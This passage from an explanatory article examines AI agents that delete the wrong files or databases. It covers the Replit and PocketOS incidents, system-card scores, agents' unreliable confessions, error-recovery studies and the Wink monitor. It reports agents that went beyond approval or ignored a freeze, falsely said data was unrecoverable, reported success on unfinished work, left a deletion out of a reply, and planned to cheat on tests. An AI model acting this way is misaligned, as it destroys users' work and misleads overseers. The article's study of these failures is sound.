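| Family photos | Yes | No | Beyond what the user had approved | Mistake |
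| Junctions | Yes | No | Yes, because of the false belief | Mistake |
| Replit | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Violation |
| Lecture notes | Unclear | Unclear | None reported | Unclear |

Many of these mistakes happened while the agent was tidying up. It was trying to remove something it had made or that nobody needed, such as a test folder, a misplaced backup or an old mirror, but it misidentified the files. People make this kind of mistake when they clear out a shared fridge and throw away a colleague's lunch. But a person tidying files will often open a folder and recognise their own work, whereas the agents in these cases seem to have relied on a name, a path or a variable.

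### What changes at the command line

Most of these agents typed commands or ran scripts instead of clicking, which rules out the most common kind of slip among agents that use the screen. A command has no coordinates, so it can't miss its target by 20 pixels or hit a pop-up that appears at the last moment.

It also makes the first of the three questions easier to answer, because a command includes its target in writing and an investigator can compare that target with the plan. With a misplaced click, the investigator has to work out from the screenshot what was at the position clicked.

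The second question becomes harder because the same text can mean different things at different times. `$HOME` refers to whatever folder the variable contains at the time, and a path through a junction leads wherever the junction points. A command can be written correctly and still delete the wrong files, so investigators need a record of the computer's state as well as of what the agent typed. With typed commands, mistakes about the computer's state tend to replace the slips of aim that happen on a screen.

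Deleting files through the terminal can also do more damage than deleting them with the mouse. If the agent had used the mouse to delete the Davidovs' photo folder, the folder would normally have gone to the trash, and Davidov could have dragged it back. The agent used the terminal, so he found nothing in the trash. A graphical program might also have shown a confirmation prompt, whereas the `f` in `rm -rf` turns such prompts off.

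Running a script carries the same risk as sending several clicks in one batch, but on a much larger scale, because the agent sees nothing until the script finishes or fails. Claude Code's script carried out 55,550 deletions based on one decision. If the agent had deleted the files one at a time and checked each result, it could have noticed a wrong deletion after the first file.

A programmer who writes a faulty cleanup script can lose just as many files just as quickly as an AI agent can. But agents also expose people who don't write scripts to this danger. Most people would organise a desktop by dragging folders around, and someone doing that is very unlikely to type `rm -rf`, but Davidov's agent ran that command when doing the job for him.

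### How often do agents delete the wrong thing?

Stories like these aren't enough to answer that question. Most come from the users who lost the files, who may leave out part of what they told the agent, and the companies have publicly confirmed only some of them. Journalists also have good reason to pick the cases with the biggest losses and the agents' funniest apologies. An agent that deletes a spare copy of a spreadsheet doesn't make the news, and neither do the many sessions in which nothing goes wrong. For the same reasons, the table above can't show that mistakes outnumber slips among deletions in general.

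Developers have begun to measure the problem in their system cards, which report a model's tests and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that simple requests such as "clean the folder" can hide dangerous commands such as `rm -rf`. It also reports that OpenAI's coding models were more likely to attempt something destructive when they came across edits the user had made while the models were working.

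The card doesn't explain why, but the agent may mistake an edit it didn't make for a fault, in which case it is again wrong about whose work it is removing. To counter this, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. It also added prompting so that the agent would ask the user about conflicts before continuing.

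OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) compares three models on two tests. The first measures whether a model preserves a user's changes and avoids accidental destruction. The second measures whether, after a long piece of work, the model can undo its own changes without disturbing the user's. Higher scores are better, and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
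|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids destructive actions | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Undoes its own changes perfectly | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Preserves the user's work | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 |

On the first test, the model with the new training did better than its predecessor. The blogger Zvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, welcomed the rise from 66% to 76% to 88% but pointed out that this still left 12%.

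The second test, which measures how well a model preserves the user's work after a long job, is less encouraging. GPT-5.3-Codex scored worst of the three on it, despite scoring best at avoiding destructive actions. It seems that a model can learn to respect a user's edits in one situation but not in another. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI had trained specifically to undo its own changes, did much better but still scored only 0.53. The second test is also more like the deletions in the news than the first, since so many of those deletions happened during cleanup.

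These scores count outcomes and don't separate slips from mistakes or violations. A model gets the same score whether it reverts a user's edit because it typed the wrong file name or because it mistook the edit for its own. OpenAI's remedies imply that it doesn't see slips as the main cause, because training a model to tell its own work from the user's would do little to prevent typing errors.

The scores also don't show how often people lose files. OpenAI built the long tests to be challenging, and the card doesn't say how many cases either test contained. Nor does it estimate how often an agent meets a dangerous conflict with a user's work in practice. Suppose such a conflict arises in one session out of 50, and the agent handles 14% of them badly, in line with GPT-5.4 Thinking's score on the first test. The agent would then do something destructive in 0.02 × 0.14 = 0.28% of sessions, or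 about one in 360. If such conflicts arose in one session out of 1,000, the figure would be about one in 7,100.

The same uncertainty affects later models. Vaughan writes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, from June 2026, classed unauthorised destructive actions as "severity-3 misalignment". That wording suggests a model acting against its user's wishes, whereas Sottiaux's explanation a month later was an honest mistake with a variable. Both can be correct, because the card's label covers a class of actions and Sottiaux described one common pattern. But a count of "unauthorised destructive actions" would not distinguish a model that ignored a freeze from one that mixed up two folders.

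It is possible in principle to estimate how often agents accidentally delete files in real use. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took stored conversations with an earlier model, had the new model rewrite the final reply, and estimated how often the new replies would break its rules. The estimate for harassment was about one reply in 2,100. Doing the same for deletions would be harder because replaying a cleanup requires a copy of the user's files from before the agent touched them, not just the conversation.

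## Can an agent explain its own mistake?

When an agent deletes a user's data, the user usually asks it what happened, and the answer often reads like a confession. Replit's agent wrote "I panicked instead of thinking". Claude told William Baude, the law professor who lost his lecture notes, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness". The agent that deleted a Windows user's folder wrote only "Sorry, typo".

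If an agent's explanations of its errors were reliable, they would often show whether an error was a slip or a mistake. But they mix claims about events with claims about the agent's state of mind, and people can check only the claims about events against a log.

A fourth confession comes from April 2026, when a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote "I guessed instead of verifying", according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

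| Statement | What a log could show | What it couldn't show |
|---|---|---|
| "I panicked instead of thinking" | Whether the agent checked anything before it ran the command | Panic |
| "Through my own carelessness" | The command, the folder, and whether the agent had looked inside | Carelessness |
| "Sorry, typo" | Whether the command differed from the agent's plan | Regret |
| "I guessed instead of verifying" | Whether the agent had read the documentation or tested the command | Whether the agent was unsure |

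PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool* reproduces the list in which Replit's agent mentioned panic. The first item is "I saw empty database queries", which a record of the queries would confirm or refute. If the log showed that the agent ran the destructive command straight after an empty result, that would establish haste but not panic.

"Sorry, typo" is the easiest of the four to test. The Taiwanese technology site KOCPC reports that the command in the user's screenshots was `rm -rf /c/Users/harih/`. This is the correctly spelled path of a real folder, so a simple misspelling is unlikely, although the agent could have left off the end of a longer path.

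An agent's account can also change with the user's tone. In its first message to Baude, quoted by NDTV, Claude named the missing files, warned that they were "not restored" and asked whether he could recover them from Dropbox. It wrote about carelessness only after Baude replied "WTF", and that second message added nothing about the cause. The first message was more useful, because Baude found the files in Dropbox.

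Jason Lemkin, the user in the Replit case, pressed much harder. He berated the agent and asked it for a grovelling apology letter to Replit's support team, as Goedecke points out in *Do not yell at the language model*. This may have shaped the tone of the agent's account, though it isn't clear that the pressure led the agent to use the word "panicked".

### A rollback the agent had ruled out

Replit's agent was also wrong about whether the damage could be undone. When Lemkin asked if he could roll the database back to an earlier state, the agent said the damage was irreversible because its command had removed the existing tables and put empty ones in their place. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back, as Vanlightly recounts.

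The AI Incident Database records that the false claim reportedly delayed the recovery. The claim also spread to Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025), which stated as fact that Replit had no rollback feature and that everything was lost.

Whether the data can be recovered depends on copies kept elsewhere. The agent's reasoning sounds sensible because removing a table does destroy its contents in the live database, but a user who believed the agent could have spent weeks rebuilding a database that a rollback would have restored.

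Crane wrote that PocketOS had begun reconstructing its records from payments, calendars and emails. Its hosting company, Railway, later restored the data. In the longer version of its confession, printed in Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession*, Cursor had called deleting a database volume the most "irreversible action possible". It isn't clear whether Crane relied on that statement or had other reasons to think the data were gone.

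Agents can also be right about whether a mistake can be undone. In *Claude deleted my file*, Rowe (2026) writes that Claude told him a lost PDF was unrecoverable because it had no Git history, no copy in the trash and no backup. A user can check each of those reasons within minutes.

Claude was less reliable about who was to blame. It accepted responsibility and explained what it should have done differently, but Rowe thinks the fault was his own, because he had given an ambiguous instruction and approved a new file with the same name as the PDF. When a script converted the new file, the result overwrote the original PDF.

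### Why an account can miss the cause

When a user asks an agent why it deleted something, the program sends the model the conversation so far, and the model writes an answer that fits it. The model has no separate record of how it arrived at the command, and it can write a fluent explanation even if the conversation doesn't contain the cause.

A chatbot can even explain and apologize for a mistake it never made. In AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, the writer told ChatGPT it had recommended hiring a giraffe as chief executive, though no such conversation had taken place. The post argues that people, including journalists, treat a chatbot's explanations and apologies as if they reflected something it had done.

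An agent's explanation of its mistake can miss the cause. In the earlier invoice example, the program fails to convert the agent's coordinates and clicks Delete instead of Archive. If the user asks what went wrong, the model's input contains a correct plan, a correct position and a screenshot with the invoices gone, but not the faulty line of code. "I clicked the wrong button" would be a natural answer, and the user might conclude that the agent needs to click more accurately.

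The model that explains a mistake is sometimes not the one that made it. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's software switched from Claude Fable to Opus 4.8 partway through the job that wiped Sebastien Guillemot's home directory. If it had switched back before he asked for an explanation, Fable would have been explaining a command that Opus 4.8 wrote, and it would probably have used the first person.

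An agent's later account of its mistake can still be useful when the evidence is in a written record. In the December 2025 case, Claude read a log and found the command that had deleted the user's home folder, and anyone with the log could check this finding. When Claude called the deletion accidental, it was guessing about intention, as a human reading the log would have been.

### Does written reasoning match what the agent does?

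Reasoning written before an action is better evidence of why an agent made a mistake than an explanation written afterwards, because the agent can't have composed it to explain the damage. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) measured how well such reasoning matches behaviour in simulated poker games between language models. Poker is convenient because a simple calculation gives a reference action for every decision.

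Wang separated two questions. Does the agent do what it has just decided to do? And does that decision follow from its own reasoning?

For the first, the agents had to write their decision on a labelled line before giving the command to fold, check, call or raise. The command contradicted the decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. These would be slips in the terms used earlier, and they are about as rare as the mismatches between words and commands in Awadallah and colleagues' web tasks.

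The result depended heavily on how Wang identified the decision. When a program instead searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise", the apparent mismatch rose to 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite. Most of this was measurement error, because the program sometimes picked the wrong option when an agent wrote, for example, that it could call but that raising was stronger. Someone skimming an agent's reasoning after an incident could misread it in the same way.

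For the second question, Wang had agents write down four things:

- their equity, meaning their estimated chance of winning;
- the pot odds, which are the cost of staying in divided by the pot plus that cost;
- the rule for choosing an action;
- their decision.

The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. If staying in costs 10 chips and the pot holds 50, the pot odds are 10 ÷ (50 + 10) = 0.167, so an agent should raise with an equity above 0.217. In one hand with these odds, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and restated the rule correctly. It then decided to call because of the hand's "marginal strength".

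Haiku contradicted its own rule like this in 218 of 1,928 decisions, or 11.3%. All but one of the 218 were too cautious. Trouble with arithmetic is therefore an unlikely explanation, since it should produce errors in both directions. DeepSeek-Reasoner contradicted its own rule in 3.1% of decisions. In a separate comparison, telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats, cut its rate from 13.9% to 6.8%.

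These contradictions were only part of the problem. Among the Haiku errors that Wang could classify, 37.8% began with a poor estimate of equity, 33.4% came from misapplying the rule and 28.8% were close calls. So if an agent's command matches its stated decision, an investigator can rule out a slip but still has to check the facts and logic behind the decision.

The very low mismatch rates probably don't carry over to clicking. In the poker game, the decision and the command were in the same reply, so the model only had to repeat a word it had just written. A computer-use agent that decides to click "Archive" has to turn that decision into screen coordinates. Wang also acknowledges that the labelled format may have changed how the agents played.

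Agreement between words and action also doesn't prove that the words caused the action. Wang cites two studies from 2023 that tested this. Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them in their explanations. Lanham and colleagues altered the models' reasoning, such as by cutting it short or inserting mistakes. If the answer stays the same after that, the model probably didn't depend on the altered part.

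Still, written reasoning can reveal things the final message leaves out. In *CRITICAL*, a post on Cursor's user forum, a user reports that an agent deleted a script after being asked a purely theoretical question. Its reasoning log contained the words "Oh no, I shouldn't have deleted the file!", but its reply didn't mention the deletion. The user concluded that the agent had tried to hide it. This is one unverified report, and the omission doesn't establish a motive.

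Developers can also damage this evidence. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a proposal for investigating agents' failures, cite work at OpenAI in which an agent wrote down its plan to cheat on a test before carrying it out. The OpenAI researchers also found that penalising models for such thoughts can teach them to hide the behaviour.

### Do models, or people, know why they acted?

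Some experiments suggest that models have a limited ability to report on their own processing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the pattern for a concept to a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

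In another test, closer to the question of slips, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the word was intended. The model usually called it an accident. When he also added the word's concept to the model's earlier internal activity, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended and give a reason for it.

A model's use of the word "accident" may therefore carry some information, because its answer in the experiment depended on more than the visible text. But the experiment also led the model to justify a word it hadn't chosen, and a 20% success rate on planted concepts is a weak basis for believing an agent's account of a deletion.

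People aren't reliable witnesses to their own reasons either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory about its cause, without observing the cause itself.

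An employee who deletes a database and says "I panicked" may be doing the same. But panic in people has other signs, such as a racing heart or shouting at the screen that a colleague might witness. There is no comparable evidence that Replit's agent panicked. Its training text does contain many human accounts of disasters in which panic is a common explanation.

### Investigating an error without a confession

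Investigators can describe what an agent got wrong without deciding what, if anything, it experienced. Ezell and colleagues adapt methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes. They look for causes in how developers built and trained the system, the circumstances in which it was working, and its "cognitive errors".

Ezell and colleagues divide cognitive errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. All four are flaws visible in an agent's output or behaviour. A failure of understanding, for example, means the agent treated one thing as another. The researchers explicitly don't assume a human-like mind behind these failures.

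According to dev.ua's *Sorry, typo*, the agent in that case had mistaken the user's folder for a failed backup. That is a failure of understanding, whereas a typo would be a failure of action execution. The category matters because it affects the remedy. Checking the spelling of paths, the obvious remedy for a typo, would not have caught this error, but looking inside the folder probably would have. The circumstances also included Unix-style paths on a Windows computer, which a developer could change.

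These categories overlap only partly with slips, lapses, mistakes and violations. Most slips are failures of action execution. But Ezell and colleagues classify both forgetting a goal and prioritizing one instruction over another as failures of decision-making, so their scheme doesn't separate lapses from violations.

The following table lists the main records that Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping. The questions apply them to the kinds of error described earlier.

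| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Everything the model received, including instructions and web pages | Was the instruction the agent broke still there? |
| Reasoning written before each action | Did the action match the plan? |
| Actions and replies, with times | Which command ran, on what path, and in what order? |
| Logs from the program around the model | Did the program change a coordinate or remove part of the history? |
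| Model version and settings | Which model acted, and can anyone repeat the run? |
| The tools' permissions and error messages | What could the agent do, and did an earlier command fail? |
| The state of the tools before, during and after the run | Did the folder exist, and what did a variable such as `$HOME` contain? |

Users rarely have all of this. A user of the coding tool Antigravity asked for a limited change and lost an essential file. The user posted *Formal Complaint Regarding Deletion of a Critical Project File* on a Google forum, suspecting a mistaken action during the edit, but had to ask Google to check its internal logs.

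Those logs may not be kept for long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. Limiting storage protects privacy, since a full log of an agent's work can include private messages and bank details. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted log in the incident report and keeping the complete one for investigators. They also recommend longer storage where errors would be especially harmful, such as when an agent makes purchases. Developers have little incentive to share what they find, so an outside investigator may need legal powers to see it.

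With enough of these records, an investigator can rerun the same moment, which is impossible with a person. For example, an investigator could restart Replit's agent from the step before the deletion, sometimes with an empty query result and sometimes with a normal one. If the agent ran the destructive command much more often after the empty result, that result helped cause the deletion, whatever the agent wrote about panic. The test would need many runs, because a model can respond differently to the same input. It would also need a copy of the database from before the deletion and the same version of the model, which the developer may have retired.

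## Do agents notice and repair their errors?

People notice most of the errors they make at a computer. *Error-Detection, Task Characteristics, and Some Consequences for Software-Design* (Zapf, 1994) reports a field study in which users detected 96.5% of their errors. The share was smaller in two laboratory experiments with word processing, and errors in complex tasks were harder to spot. The software helped users detect at most 22% of the errors, and half were errors that only the user could have detected. A program can underline a misspelled name, but it has no way to detect that the user meant to write to a different customer.

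People can't always fix the errors they notice. The German office workers in Brodbeck and colleagues' study needed help with more than 11% of their errors, or roughly 130 of the 1,155. They turned to colleagues, manuals, help menus and advisory services, even though most of their work was routine.

### How people catch slips and mistakes

People usually catch slips sooner than mistakes. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues explain why in their review *Prospective issues for error detection* (2005). A slip conflicts with what the person intended, so they can often detect it from the action itself. For example, a typist may know that a finger has hit the wrong key without looking at the screen. When people make a mistake, they do what they intended, so they can discover the error only from the result, and only if they know what the result should have been.

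Sellen (1994), in *Detection of Everyday Errors*, collected nearly 600 slips and mistakes in a diary study and found that people notice them in three broad ways. They notice something about the action, something about its outcome, or they run into a "limiting function", an obstacle that stops them from going on, such as a door that won't open because they picked the wrong key. If all three fail, another person may have to point out the error.

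Aviation reports show a similar pattern. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) found relatively few slips among reported incidents, apparently because pilots corrected them before anything unsafe happened. Lapses and mistakes were more common, and in most of them an air traffic controller had to step in. But pilots don't report every error, so we can't tell from these incidents how many lapses and mistakes pilots caught themselves.

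Omissions are an exception to the rule that slips are easy to catch. Someone who forgets to attach a file to an email sees nothing unusual on the screen. According to Blavier and colleagues, omissions are harder to detect than any other error.

Agents have fewer ways to catch a slip than people do. An agent usually sees the screen again only after a click, so it has to detect misdirected clicks from their results, just as it detects mistakes. This often works, because an unchanged page is a fairly obvious sign that a click missed.

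Obstacles are also less effective at stopping agents than people. A locked door stops a person whether or not they understand why it is locked, but an error message is only text for a model to take into account. When Gemini CLI's command to create a folder failed, nothing prevented the agent from moving files into the nonexistent folder.

### Giving agents a second chance

Hu and colleagues tested whether agents notice errors that they missed the first time. They took failed runs in which annotators had marked the root cause and restarted each one 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after it. The same agent then continued the run, with the task and the recent history in its input but no warning that anything was wrong. It had up to 100 more steps and three tries at each case.

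A model judged whether the agent had recognised a problem in the earlier work, based on the agent's written reasoning. The ranges below cover the six restart points.

| Agent | Noticed the error | Completed the task in at least one of three tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 16.2–32.3% | 18.9–25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8–44.0% | 0–7.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.8–18.5% | 7.4–23.1% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 21.8–32.7% | 2.3–6.4% |
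| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 14.3–25.8% | 0–1.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 14.1–26.1% | 0–0.9% |

These figures are not comparable with the 96.5% for office workers. Zapf counted all kinds of errors, including those that people noticed at once, whereas Hu and colleagues tested only errors that the agent had already failed to undo. For a person who catches 965 of 1,000 errors, the fair comparison is how many of the remaining 35 they would catch on a second look.

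The measure of awareness is also narrow because it covers only the first three pieces of reasoning after the restart. An agent that realises its error ten steps later counts as unaware. This may help explain why GPT 5.5, restarted after 20 steps, completed 25.5% of the tasks but was counted as noticing the error only 16.2% of the time.

Agents that complete more tasks don't necessarily notice more of their errors. On MyPCBench, the benchmark that supplied the source tasks, Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of tasks in at least one of three tries, compared with 5.1% for OpenCUA-72B, an open model. Yet Kimi-K3 noticed a smaller share of its errors than OpenCUA-72B did at every restart point.

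A strong agent may miss its own errors because it avoids the obvious ones, so those it does make are harder to see. But this can't be the whole explanation, because at least some of the errors that Kimi-K3 missed were noticeable. Hu and colleagues also gave Kimi-K3's failed runs to a much weaker model that they had trained to recover from errors. When this model took over straight after the root cause, it noticed 25.0% of the errors, while Kimi-K3 noticed 13.9%.

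### Why noticing an error isn't enough

Agents succeeded in 15.6% of the runs in which they noticed the error and 12.2% of the others, with each of the six agents weighted equally. When Claude Opus 4.8 took over after five steps, it noticed 44.0% of the errors, the highest rate that any of the six agents reached on its own failed runs, but completed none of the tasks.

Blavier and colleagues separate three stages that a person has to go through after an error: detecting that something is wrong, identifying what it is, and recovering from it. An agent can fail at any of them. In the trophy task described earlier, EvoCUA-32B counted nine award categories instead of ten and ordered nine trophies. A full repair would require it to:

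1. notice that the number of trophies is wrong;
2. go back to the document and find that there are ten categories;
3. order one more trophy, and not another ten;
4. correct anything else that it had based on the number nine.

An agent that completes only the first two steps has noticed and understood its error, but the order is still wrong. Hu and colleagues found that agents often recognised a problem but left the affected data unchanged or repaired only some of the consequences.

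Some errors can't be undone. GPT 5.5 emailed a colleague invented details about a team project, and the best it could do afterward was send a correction. Blavier and colleagues count this as recovery too, since people who can't reverse an error often try to limit the damage.

Agents still succeeded in 12.2% of the runs in which they hadn't noticed the error. Some probably noticed it later, after the part of the reasoning that the judge read. Others may have succeeded without noticing it. For example, an agent that had failed because it ran out of permitted actions might have needed only the extra steps.

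The success rates for single runs don't fit well with the results for three tries. One agent succeeded in 34.7% of the runs in which it noticed the error and 31.1% of the others, but no agent in the table completed more than 25.5% of tasks even with three tries. This is perhaps because a program scored the single runs, while a model scored the three-try results. The model was slightly strict. In a check of 80 tasks, it rejected five that human judges had passed and accepted none that they had failed. The small difference between 15.6% and 12.2% is therefore more informative than either number alone.

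### When an error stays hidden

Agents can't easily repair an error before it becomes visible. Of the 619 errors, 602 became visible before the run ended, but 361 of those (60.0%) did so only at the final step. By then, the agent had usually done a lot of work that built on the error.

This delay can make an error easier to notice but harder to repair. Suppose the agent with nine trophies later has to match each one to a winner. The number nine looks normal when it places the order. Twenty-five steps later, one winner has no trophy, which clearly shows that something went wrong. But the order has already gone through, and the screenshot of the document with the ten categories is no longer in the agent's input. The agent has to work out where the error came from and open the document again.

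Hu and colleagues suggest that their results follow this pattern. Agents kept only their 20 most recent steps, so the root cause dropped out of view between the last two restart points. These are the four agents that completed any tasks at either point:

| Agent | Noticed, after 20 steps | Noticed, after 25 steps | Completed, after 20 steps | Completed, after 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 16.2% | 21.0% | 25.5% | 18.9% |
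| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8% | 27.3% | 7.7% | 0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 18.5% | 15.0% | 23.1% | 9.1% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 32.7% | 21.8% | 4.6% | 2.3% |

All four agents completed fewer tasks at the later point, which fits the idea that repair gets harder. The evidence that errors get easier to notice is weaker, because awareness rose for two agents and fell for the other two.

The strongest agents also had very few cases. GPT 5.5 had 69 across all six restart points, or about 12 at each, so one case changes the rate at a restart point by more than eight percentage points. Opus 4.8 had 139 in total. The two restart points also don't cover the same errors, because the later one includes only runs that lasted long enough and errors that stayed hidden long enough. The explanation is plausible, but these results don't establish it.

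### Reporting success on an unfinished task

An agent can miss an error until the end of a task, as Kimi-K3 did when it tried to place the user's usual Sweetgreen order, described earlier. It failed to open the order history at step 3 and falsely reported success at step 43. By about step 24, the agent's 20-step history no longer included the failed attempt.

At step 3, the agent only had to try the order history again to repair its error. When Hu and colleagues' trained model took over at that point, it noticed the error and recovered.

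Kimi-K3 had instructions in its prompt not to stop until it had produced what the user asked for and verified that the result looked correct. But any salad order can look correct, and only the order history, which the agent had never seen, could show whether this was the usual one. People, too, can recognise a wrong result only if they know what the right one looks like.

Stopping too early, which includes reporting success while important parts of the task are unfinished, was the root cause of 10.8% of the failures. False reports of success are probably more common than that, because Hu and colleagues' count of root causes leaves out runs like the Sweetgreen one, which ended with a false report but had its root cause at step 3. Many of the runs whose errors became visible only at the final step may also have ended with a false report, though an agent can also reach its last step by running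 out of permitted actions.

A false report isn't necessarily a lie. The log can help to separate several possibilities:

- The latest screenshot shows unfinished work, and the agent misread or ignored it.
- The evidence of unfinished work has dropped out of the agent's input, which makes the report a lapse.
- The agent never checked, and claimed success without any evidence.

A user who sees only the final message can't tell these apart from each other or from a true report. Agents that declared success also easily misled the models Sun and colleagues tested as judges.

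People also lose track of what they have done. Blavier and colleagues describe people skipping an action because they believe they have already done it, or repeating one because they believe they haven't. When asked whether they have done something, people tend to check the result instead of searching their memory, for example by tasting the coffee to find out whether they put sugar in it. An agent could similarly open the list of recent transfers before it sends money, which might have prevented the duplicate payment in OS-Omni.

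Newer agents still leave many long tasks partly finished. On OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks take a person more than an hour, the best agent on the public leaderboard in September 2026 completed 44.3% of tasks. The best score with partial credit was 77.7%. Hu and colleagues infer from this gap that agents do most of a task and then fail on a few steps. The scores don't show whether the agents noticed those failures or what they told the user.

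### Can agents learn to recover?

Most training data for computer-use agents show tasks going well, so a model sees few examples of someone finding an old error and repairing it. Hu and colleagues created 8,577 such examples from agents' failed runs. They gave Qwen3.5-35B-A3B the history of a failed run with a hint about which step was wrong. If it couldn't finish the task, they added the evidence that conflicted with that step and then, if that failed, the data the step had affected. A stronger model took over if none of these hints worked.

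They kept a continuation only if a program confirmed that it completed the task. They then removed the hint, so that each training example showed an agent finding the error without help, and trained the same Qwen model on these examples.

Any additional practice on these tasks might have helped, so Hu and colleagues also trained a second copy of the model on successful runs of the same workflows. Both copies received about the same amount of training text. The first two columns below are averages over Qwen's own failed runs. The last two show results on ordinary tasks started from the beginning, with at most three tries. Odysseys is a benchmark on live websites that weren't part of the training.

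| Training | Errors noticed | Failed runs completed | MyPCBench | Odysseys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

Training on recoveries helped much more than training on successful runs, so the improvement didn't come only from more training. The improvement also carried over to Odysseys, which suggests that the model learned something more general than how to repair these particular errors.

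The model had become much better at noticing errors but only slightly better at repairing them completely. Its partial credit on its failed runs rose from 5.0% to 16.1%, but it still completed only 1.9% of them, and none when the takeover came 20 or more steps after the root cause.

Another weakness of the awareness score is that every test case contains an error, so a model could score well by doubting all earlier work, right or wrong. In practice, such a model would waste time and might undo correct work. The better results on ordinary tasks suggest that the training didn't mainly teach the model to doubt everything, though they don't rule out some false alarms.

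People can also get better at catching errors they know they tend to make. Blavier and colleagues give the example of writing the previous year's date in January. Someone who knows they do this can check the date even if nothing seemed wrong as they wrote it. The training may have had a similar effect by teaching the model which kinds of earlier work were worth checking.

### When another model points out the error

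Another approach is to have a second model watch the agent. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for coding agents at Meta. The agents write and review code for thousands of developers, so the results come from everyday work rather than a benchmark.

Nanda and colleagues first used a model to look for problems in 42,920 sessions, and it flagged 29.2% of them. The agent hadn't followed the user's instructions in 16.0% of sessions and had repeatedly failed to use a tool correctly in 14.0%. Unrequested changes appeared in 6.6% and endless repetition in 5.2%. One session could have several of these problems.

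Wink reads the session record at regular intervals while the agent works. If it finds a problem, it adds corrective advice to the agent's input. In one session, the user asked for a thorough review with a particular tool, but the agent started reading the code itself. Wink added a note advising it to run the tool with the right settings, and the agent did so and completed the task.

Agents recovered in 90.9% of the sessions in which Wink intervened once, and in 79.1% of those in which it intervened more than once. These rates are far higher than those in Hu and colleagues' experiment, but here the agents didn't have to notice their errors themselves, because Wink identified the problem for them. "Recovered" also meant only that the problem stopped and the agent made clear progress over the next 15 steps. An agent that stopped rereading the same file and made such progress would count as recovered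 even if it never completed the task.

A model also judged whether the agents had recovered. Nanda and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand and found that about 86% of the recoveries it reported were real. If that figure holds for all the sessions with one intervention, the share of confirmed recoveries falls from 90.9% to about 78%. The true recovery rate could be somewhat higher, because the model counted unclear cases as failures.

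Some agents would have recovered without any advice, so the recovery rate alone can't show how much Wink helped. In a separate test, Nanda and colleagues had Wink look for problems in two random groups of sessions but give advice in only one. Wink found a problem in 18.6% of its checks in the group without advice and 15.1% in the group with it, a reduction of about a fifth.

The practical benefits were smaller still. In a 15-day trial, half of the traffic ran with Wink and half without it. With Wink, engineers had to step in 4.2% less often per session, and 5.07% of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29% without it.

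A more capable model doesn't necessarily remove the need for such help. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions in 13.2% of sessions, compared with 18.7% for the smaller Sonnet 4.5, but it got stuck repeating itself more often (3.6% of sessions, compared with 2.2%). Their successors may behave differently.

Nanda and colleagues also examined a sample of sessions in which the agent hadn't recovered. The most common reason, at 37%, was that the agent had ignored Wink's advice. In 22% of the sessions, the agent had ended the task too early.

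## What do the errors say about reliability?

An agent that completes a task once may fail when it tries the same task again. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent running GPT-5 completed about 78% of OSWorld tasks in at least one of ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. On about 42% of the tasks, then, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

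An average success rate can't show this, so researchers use two other measures. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in k runs, and pass^k is the share that it completes every time. To estimate pass^k, they run each task n times and count the successes, c. The chance that k of those runs, picked at random, all succeeded is

C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

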